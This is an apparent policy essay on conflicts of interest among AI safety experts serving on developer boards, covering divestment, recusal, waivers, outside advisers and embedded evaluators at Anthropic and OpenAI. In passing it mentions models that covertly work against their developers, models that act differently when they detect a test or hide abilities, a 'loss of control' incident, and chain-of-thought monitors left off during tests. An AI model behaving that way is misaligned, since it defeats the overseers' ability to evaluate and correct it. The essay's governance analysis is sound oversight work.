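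Stock is easiest to sell when the developer is publicly listed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. A former researcher with $85 million of stock would own about a million shares, less than a thousandth of the number offered, so finding buyers should not be difficult. Her main obstacle is the lock-up, which restricts sales after the offering. If she could sell 10% on the first day, as current staff could, she would raise $8.5 million and still hold $76.5 million. According to The Tech Portal, the restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders, until May 2027, and up to a year for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company.

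A candidate who has agreed to sell her shares in the developer on a future date has an unusually bad incentive until then. Suppose she joins the safety committee in January and will sell in May. A model release in March could raise the price she gets, but she would lose nothing if it caused a disaster in July, whereas a long-term shareholder would lose money. If her shares are locked up after a public offering, the banks that arranged it can usually release her early, and a developer that needed an expert quickly could ask them to. Otherwise she should probably wait to join until she has sold.

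OpenAI's shares are harder to sell. In October 2026 the company was still laying the groundwork for a public offering, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Until the company goes public, a candidate who holds shares may need its permission to sell them and become independent of it. OpenAI could buy the shares back, but a generous price would look like a favour from the company she was about to oversee, so an independent valuer should set the price.

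Giving shares away can be quicker than selling them because a gift needs no buyer. American tax law also encourages gifts of stock, since the donor usually avoids tax on the gain and can often deduct the shares' value from her income. But the recipient matters, as it did with Moskovitz's stake, because a gift removes the donor's interest only if the charity sells the shares promptly or has no connection with her.

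A blind trust, in which someone else manages her wealth without telling her what it holds, is a weak remedy for a single large holding. She knows which shares she put in and will assume they are still there until she hears otherwise. US ethics rules therefore treat an official who puts shares into an approved blind trust as still having a conflict over them until the trustee sells them or their value falls below $1,000. If the shares are private and nobody may buy them, the trustee can't sell them any more easily than she could.

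Tax is another obstacle to divestment. A researcher whose $50 million of stock cost her almost nothing would owe about $12 million in federal tax if she sold it all, plus any state tax. When ethics rules require an executive branch official to sell, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets her put the proceeds into government bonds or broad investment funds and pay the tax only when she sells those. Company directors can't get this relief. Congress could extend it to safety directors, although voters might object to a tax break for people this wealthy.

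Anthropic's trust avoids these complications by barring trustees from having any financial stake in the company. Christiano served under this rule, and many experts own no Anthropic shares, so the rule is unlikely to explain Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust is not a safety body. It is more likely to exclude the company's former staff. The trust agreement is not public, so, as loops points out, it is unclear whether a trustee's husband could own Anthropic shares or whether she could own OpenAI shares herself. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trust could publish a declaration of a trustee's interests each time it renews a term.

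### How Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake

The best-known divestment in AI safety concerned a bill rather than a board seat. In July 2024, Dan Hendrycks divested from Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded and in which Kolter has an interest. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI models.

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July. Three days later, the news site Pirate Wires (2024) argued that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest, because the company seemed well placed to sell the kind of auditing data the bill would require. Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor or design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the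 appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The blog Astral Codex Ten later put the value of the shares he gave away at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for inventing the conflict. The valuation is uncertain, since Gray Swan was a new private company. But the conflict was real, whatever his critics' motives. Someone who helps write a law has a conflict of interest if he owns part of a business that could profit from it, even if the shares don't change what he writes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two months later, so it is unknown whether it would have brought Gray Swan any customers.

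Hendrycks gave up his shares within days, but only after a journalist had raised the problem. Doing so removed his financial interest but did not end his relationship with Gray Swan or his influence over the bill. Kolter joined OpenAI's board the following month, and OpenAI disclosed his role at Gray Swan but announced no similar divestment. Kolter arguably has more reason to sell than Hendrycks did, because Gray Swan's test results may reach the committee he chairs, whereas Hendrycks's conflict depended on a bill that never became law.

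Hendrycks also avoided financial ties when he became a safety adviser to xAI. He told TIME that he had no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that when he began advising Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, he joked that the role paid 12 times as much. Similar terms for directors would remove the financial tie created by paying them in stock. But few researchers could afford to give away $20 million or work for $1, so a board that expected either would mainly be choosing from people with money or another salary.

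### Stepping out of particular decisions

Recusal works best when a conflict is narrow and easy to recognise in advance. If OpenAI's safety committee were deciding whether to hire Gray Swan, Kolter could sit out that decision and remain almost as useful to the committee. If the committee reviewed 12 releases a year and Gray Swan supplied important evidence for two of them, he could recuse himself from those two and still judge the other ten.

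Recusal would not work for a director with $85 million of the developer's stock, because any major release could move the share price. She would miss nearly all the committee's work if she recused herself whenever she had a conflict, and even if she stepped back only from the releases most likely to affect the price, she would miss the ones for which the board most needed her. Before appointing an expert, a board could go through the past year's agenda and count the decisions she would have missed. If there are more than a few, it should insist on divestment or choose someone else.

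Recusal causes more problems on small committees. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, so if either recused, the other would decide alone. OpenAI's committee had only one safety expert, Kolter, until September 2026, and his recusal would have left it with no expert to interpret the evidence. Christiano can now take his place for a decision involving Gray Swan, which is a good reason to have two experts with different ties.

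On a full board, a recusal can also shift power towards managers. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so if one director recused herself, the other six could split three to three. According to loops, the company's charter before its listing let the chief executive break a tie. The charter may have changed, but on any board with a similar rule, an expert's recusal could leave the final decision to the chief executive she was meant to oversee.

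Recusal is also easy to weaken. A director may abstain from the vote but still argue in the discussion, or share her view with a colleague beforehand. She may also define her conflict so narrowly that it rarely requires recusal. A board can reduce these problems by withholding the relevant papers from her, asking her to leave before the discussion starts, and recording the reason in the minutes. Another independent director should decide when she must recuse herself, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts.

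In some cases she should still answer technical questions before she leaves. If her organisation ran the test under discussion, she may be the only person who knows why it stopped after 300 attempts. She could answer in writing so that the minutes show exactly what she contributed.

### When an expert has two public duties

Recusal can protect one institution while weakening another. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he kept his job as an adviser at a government centre but agreed to stay out of all model evaluations at the centre, which is short of expertise. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, other staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research. Its last two directors had both left within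 months, one of them within days of being hired.

At $250,000 a person, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, so losing even one of them from the centre's main work matters. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it presumably knew how limited the centre's resources were.

Resignation might have been better for the government than recusal. If Christiano had left, the centre could have used his salary to hire someone who could evaluate models. But while he stays, the centre keeps his advice on other subjects, which may well be worth more than a junior replacement. The centre can judge that better than OpenAI can. When a board wants someone who already has a role at a public institution, it should ask the institution what it would lose, and the institution should publish the terms it accepts.

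### Waivers with public disclosure

Sometimes a board's best candidate will have a tie she can't remove in time. The board could then appoint her under a waiver, as the FDA does with some of its outside advisers.

A waiver for a director of an AI developer should be public and specific enough for outsiders to challenge. It would need to state:

- what the tie is and roughly how much it is worth
- how widely the board searched, and why it did not choose someone without the tie
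- which decisions she will stay out of
- when the waiver expires

A researcher's nonprofit might get a third of its budget from an early investor in the developer. The board could waive this conflict of interest and appoint her for two years, while disclosing the grant and requiring her to report any talks about renewing it. If the investor doubled the grant a month after she approved a release, outsiders would then know to look closely at a connection they might otherwise miss.

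A candidate's wish to keep a large shareholding is a poor reason for a waiver, because she can usually remove the conflict by selling or giving away the shares, even if it takes a few months. Boards could refuse waivers for holdings worth more than one year of a director's cash pay, which is $100,000 at Anthropic. The exact limit matters less than setting it before there is a candidate everyone wants.

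Managers should not grant these waivers, because they choose the evidence the director will review. At Anthropic, the trustees could grant them to the directors they elect. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board could grant them, with notice to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Once a conflict is disclosed, a board may treat it as solved. Waivers should therefore expire, so that the board has to search again, and a developer that keeps renewing the same waiver should have to show that it searched.

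### Which remedy fits which tie

The table matches each tie to the remedy that removes most of it at a tolerable cost.

| Tie | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job at the developer | A one-year gap that counts all paid work | Friendships and pride in past work |
| Hope of a job there later | A one-year ban on hiring former directors, and disclosure of job talks | Hope of a job after the ban ends |
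| Shares she can sell, in the developer or a rival | Sale before she joins, then pay in cash | Loyalty to former colleagues |
| Private or locked-up shares | A gift to an unconnected charity, or a delay until she can sell | Little financial interest once the shares are gone |
| Grant from an investor in a developer | Several years' money in advance, or a public waiver | The need to renew the grant |
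| Her organisation's contract with the developer | Recusal if it affects few decisions, otherwise an end to the contract | Her organisation's hope of future work |
| Government post | Resignation, or recusal on terms the government publishes | A loss of expertise for the government |
| Close relative at the developer | Recusal if the relative's work is narrow, otherwise another candidate | Loyalty to the relative |
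| Secrets from a former employer | None, though the secrets lose value with time | A duty to keep quiet about known dangers |
| Friendships and a shared outlook | None | Most of the tie |

The last two ties also affect people who have done everything a board could ask, such as an expert who left a developer six years ago, sold her shares and lives on a university salary. A board can't remove either tie, but it can appoint her alongside a second expert who has never worked with the people whose evidence both directors are judging.

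## Outside advisers in place of expert directors

A board could choose its directors for independence and judgement and hire outside advisers for technical expertise. Boards routinely do this in other areas, hiring a bank to value a company before they sell it or lawyers when they face a lawsuit. If the same approach worked for AI safety, a developer could fill its safety committee with people like Ben Bernanke or Vas Narasimhan, who have weighed difficult evidence in other fields, and could choose from thousands of candidates instead of a handful.

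### How Delaware law protects directors who take advice

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or outside experts. Reliance on an outside expert is protected only if the directors reasonably believe the question falls within her competence and she was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a page from an open law casebook, says the protection exists because directors manage the corporation but can't verify every detail they are given.

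In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a large severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat directors' defence that they relied on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors never relied on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed a problem so obvious that no advice could excuse missing it. A safety committee would probably lose its protection if it asked a specialist in biased lending software to judge a cyberattack test, but would probably keep it if it asked a respected tester who made an honest mistake.

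Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on the company's own staff as well as those who rely on outside advisers. Directors who approve a release because they believed the managers' paper may be as safe from damages as directors who paid an outsider to check it, so the section gives boards little reason to pay for outside advice.

Directors also have to watch for their advisers' conflicts of interest. When the ambulance company Rural/Metro sold itself in 2011, its bank, RBC, was also trying to earn fees by lending to the buyer. A Delaware judge later held that the directors had breached their duties, partly by not keeping track of what the bank was doing, and that RBC was liable for helping them do so. The law firm Skadden (2014) took the ruling as a warning that section 141(e) does not fully protect even conscientious directors. A safety committee that never asked whether its adviser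 owned shares in a rival developer would be making a similar mistake.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Section 141(e) should protect directors who have conflicts of interest. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that it should if they relied on the expert reasonably and in good faith. Under this reading, a former researcher on the board who still owned $50 million of the developer's stock could approve a release on an outside tester's advice and keep the section's protection. That might make such people easier to recruit, but it would also protect them on the votes that outsiders have most reason to distrust.

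### Advisers, board staff and auditors

Advisers are most useful to a board that hires them itself and can show them the evidence without going through managers. It wasn't clear that OpenAI's first arrangement did either. When OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, it said that the company would retain outside experts to support the committee, and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce already advised the company on security. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published less than four months later, doesn't mention either man. It describes a committee that hears about safety tests from the company's leaders and regularly meets the company's safety and security teams.

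Federal law lets audit committees at listed American companies hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. Committees that set executives' pay must consider an adviser's ties to the company before hiring her, including how much of her firm's revenue comes from the company and whether she owns its shares. Neither rule covers safety committees, but a developer could write both into its safety committee's charter.

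An adviser who visits before each release will miss things that someone there every day would notice. A committee could therefore employ its own technical staff, who would read test logs and incident reports and answer only to the directors. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish how much money, staff and access to its technology the SSC receives.

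Part-time directors could use the help. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but even a fraction of 80 incidents would be more than a few directors could investigate in their spare time. Three staff at $1 million a year each, including computing, would cost 0.3% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in 2026. They would not need to be eminent. The middle estimate of the candidate pool excluded 85% of technical safety staff because they were too junior for a board, but many of them could read a test log. The committee should appoint these advisers, pay them in cash and be the only body that can dismiss them.

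Experts take on less by joining a standing advisory panel than by becoming directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, describes a panel that sits outside the board of directors, so its members need not take on a director's duties. The paper sets out five choices for a company that wants such a panel: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

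Axon, which makes Tasers, had a panel that could only advise. In 2022 most of its members voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but the company announced plans for such drones soon afterwards. Axon paused the project after nine members resigned, a form of pressure they could use only once.

Drug trials have a better version of the same idea. The company running a large trial often appoints outside doctors and statisticians to review the results as they come in. These reviewers can see who received the drug, although the company's own staff usually can't, and they recommend stopping the trial if the drug seems to be doing harm. The company pays them and makes the final decision, but it can't filter the evidence they see. An AI developer could send its raw test results to a panel before managers summarise them.

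Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work as managers claim. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends that the head of internal audit answer to the board for the substance of the work and to managers only for administration. Schuett has argued that frontier developers need such auditors, and the White House accord calls for a similar team. Internal auditors can see records that an outsider would have to negotiate for, but they depend on the developer for their careers and often own its stock. Some of their most useful work doesn't require deep knowledge of AI. For example, before the Hugging Face incident, an auditor with a checklist could have discovered that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the tests.

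An outside auditor's opinion can also reassure people outside the company. In a financial audit, the audit committee hires the auditor, the company pays, and accounting standards define what counts as an error. No comparable standard exists for a model's safety, so two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. AI developers could promise to do the same now, which would make it harder for them to replace a strict safety auditor quietly.

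### What came of the promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November both companies had signed up evaluators, but only Anthropic claimed to be providing the promised level of access.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who does other significant business with the developer. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but it may not want to endanger the joint business.

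METR was a stronger choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was also an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

An earlier METR project, which an Anthropic co-founder described as separate from the pledge, gives some idea of what this access can produce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had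 found most informative. Anthropic said those details could help other developers move faster. The removal seriously limits what the public can learn, but the company could show its own directors all the evidence.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. If he was right, evaluators would have trouble learning what the staff knew, whatever their contracts allowed.

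OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Their terms vary a great deal:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve its staff and any request for more access.
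- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though the work will be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

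Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the programme did not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But one of Transluce's terms is valuable to directors because it gives the SSC Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The committee will therefore see an account of OpenAI's tests that the company's managers did not write. Transluce can also complain to the committee about its access.

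The table compares the main arrangements. Where no rule fixes the terms, it gives the most likely ones.

| Form | Who hires | Who pays | Who sees the raw evidence | Must the board answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's adviser | The committee, or managers for it | The developer | Managers, who decide what to pass on unless the committee insists | No |
| Board staff | The committee | The developer or its foundation | The staff, every day | No, but they report to it directly |
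| Advisory panel | Usually managers | The developer | Managers, unless the charter gives the panel access | Only if the charter says so |
| Internal audit | Managers, ideally with the committee's consent | The developer | The auditors | Under the accord, the committee must make sure problems are fixed |
| Outside auditor | The committee or managers | The developer | The auditor, within its contract | As for internal audit |
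| Embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic for Accenture; METR takes no money from developers | METR, with employee-like access | No published duty |
| Embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing | Assessors, within limits that OpenAI sets | No published duty |

### The same few experts

Advisers come from the same small field as expert directors and often have the same ties to developers. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test its methods of training models not to scheme, and it must now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Apollo may know the subject better than anyone else, but it could end up assessing methods that its own work helped to shape. Goodfire reportedly turned down an approach from OpenAI, which had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Refusing was a sign of independence, but a company has an unusual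 reason to please a client that might still want to buy it.

There are also too few outside advisers. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a team of six, like Apollo's at OpenAI, they would need 36 people. That is most of METR's and Apollo's combined technical staff in the 2025 count, and those staff have other work. METR (2026) raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to grow, but it will recruit from the same field as everyone else.

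New state audit requirements add to the demand. Illinois SB 315 calls for independent audits of frontier developers, and California's registry of AI auditors is meant to help companies find auditors. But a registry doesn't train auditors, and many of those who sign up may specialise in checking hiring or lending software for bias. They would be little help in evaluating a model that might detect that it is being tested. An audit firm also shouldn't check safeguards that it advised the board to approve, so each developer may need separate experts for advice and auditing.

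The shortage is still easier to manage with advisers than with directors, because an adviser can serve several boards. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas antitrust law would probably stop one person from being a director of both. Four people advising all six signatories could do part of the work that would otherwise require twelve expert directors. But they would have to keep six companies' secrets, and if their method for detecting deception was poor, all six boards would be relying on it.

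A board can also choose a different adviser for each question. It might ask SecureBio about biological weapons and someone else about cyberattacks, and if one of them had a conflict of interest, it could hire a replacement for that decision alone. A director with the same conflict would have to recuse herself, and the committee would have to decide without her.

Some experts who would refuse a board seat might agree to advise. A director owes loyalty to the company and must keep its secrets, while an adviser has no vote and no such general duty, and can negotiate the right to publish, as Apollo and Transluce did. An adviser can also return to her research after six weeks. In the middle estimate of the candidate pool, only a quarter of otherwise suitable experts would accept a seat, so even a modest rise in willingness would help.

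### Knowing whom to believe

A board with no expert may not know what to ask its advisers, or what to do when they disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both sides knew the subject well and had seen much of the same evidence. A lay director would have struggled to tell who was right, and under section 141(e) she could probably have relied on whichever view she preferred.

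Hiring a second adviser may add little if the board cannot tell which adviser is right when the two disagree. Suppose that two advisers each judge 80% of releases correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. When they disagree, a lay board that picks one at random will be right half the time. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, the same as with one adviser. A director who could tell which adviser was right in three of four disagreements would raise it to 88%.

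A lay board could instead decide in advance to delay a release whenever its advisers disagree. On the same assumptions, only 4% of dangerous models would get past both advisers, but the board would also delay 36% of safe ones. The true figure for dangerous models is probably higher than 4%, because advisers from a small field share methods and may make the same mistakes.

Directors also need to know how much to trust an adviser's report. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Other advisers may not volunteer such problems, so a lay board should ask every adviser which parts of the analysis a person checked.

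### Making advice count

Even good advice is useless if a board ignores it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo, 2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. An expert director at least has a vote, but on a committee of five her colleagues can outvote her, and if she keeps the committee's discussions confidential, nobody outside will know she disagreed. An adviser with the right to publish may have more influence than a director who is outvoted.

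Delaware law gives boards some reason to take a written warning seriously. Directors can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore clear signs of serious wrongdoing, because that counts as bad faith. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, who had no system for hearing about food safety before contaminated products killed three people. An adviser's memo would make it much harder for directors to claim ignorance. But judges have mostly applied this rule to breaches of the law, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

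A developer could strengthen the incentive by requiring its safety committee to answer each of the adviser's serious objections in writing before a release. Without such a rule, managers can go ahead without addressing the objections. The committee could still disagree, but it would have to give reasons that the adviser could dispute. The company could publish the exchange later, with secrets removed.

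### Directors from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and security

Experts from other dangerous fields are easier to find, and most have no ties to an AI developer. What they know best is how organisations come to miss warnings:

- Someone from aviation knows the value of learning about near misses. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which passes on the lessons without their names. After OpenAI's dismissals, she might ask whether staff still felt safe reporting problems.
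- A nuclear engineer expects operators to know in advance which readings require a shutdown. When OpenAI's staff advised in June 2026 that stopping a suspicious test was not required, she would have wanted to know what reading would have required it.
- A doctor who has run drug trials insists on choosing the measure of success before seeing any results. That would stop managers from setting a pass mark that the model had already met.
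- A security specialist assumes that attackers will adapt. Her knowledge is the closest to a safety expert's, and she could question the isolation of a test environment without much help.

Their experience has limits. An AI model might learn to behave better when it detects a test, without anyone intending it. Reactors don't do this, and Volkswagen's diesels cut their emissions during tests only because engineers deliberately programmed them to. A model may also have hidden abilities that appear when someone gives it better instructions, which is unusual for an aircraft. These industries learn from long records of similar machines, while a developer may replace its best model within months.

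Boeing shows that a director's distinguished safety record in another field isn't enough to prevent safety failures. In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing set up a board safety committee and recruited John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. This accident doesn't prove that the committee failed, and the committee may have prevented others, but even an expert in reactor safety may not learn that a factory has failed to record its work.

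One safety expert beside several such directors would be much better than none. The expert could explain why a low test score might be misleading, and the other directors could ask who had known about a problem and why nobody had stopped the test. Recruitment would also be more realistic, because six boards would need only six experts, half the middle estimate for a pool that excludes shareholders but includes grantees.

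A single expert on the committee still leaves gaps, but is probably enough if the committee also has its own technical staff, who can challenge her in writing, and an outside adviser who can take her place when she has a conflict of interest. A committee with neither should appoint a second expert.
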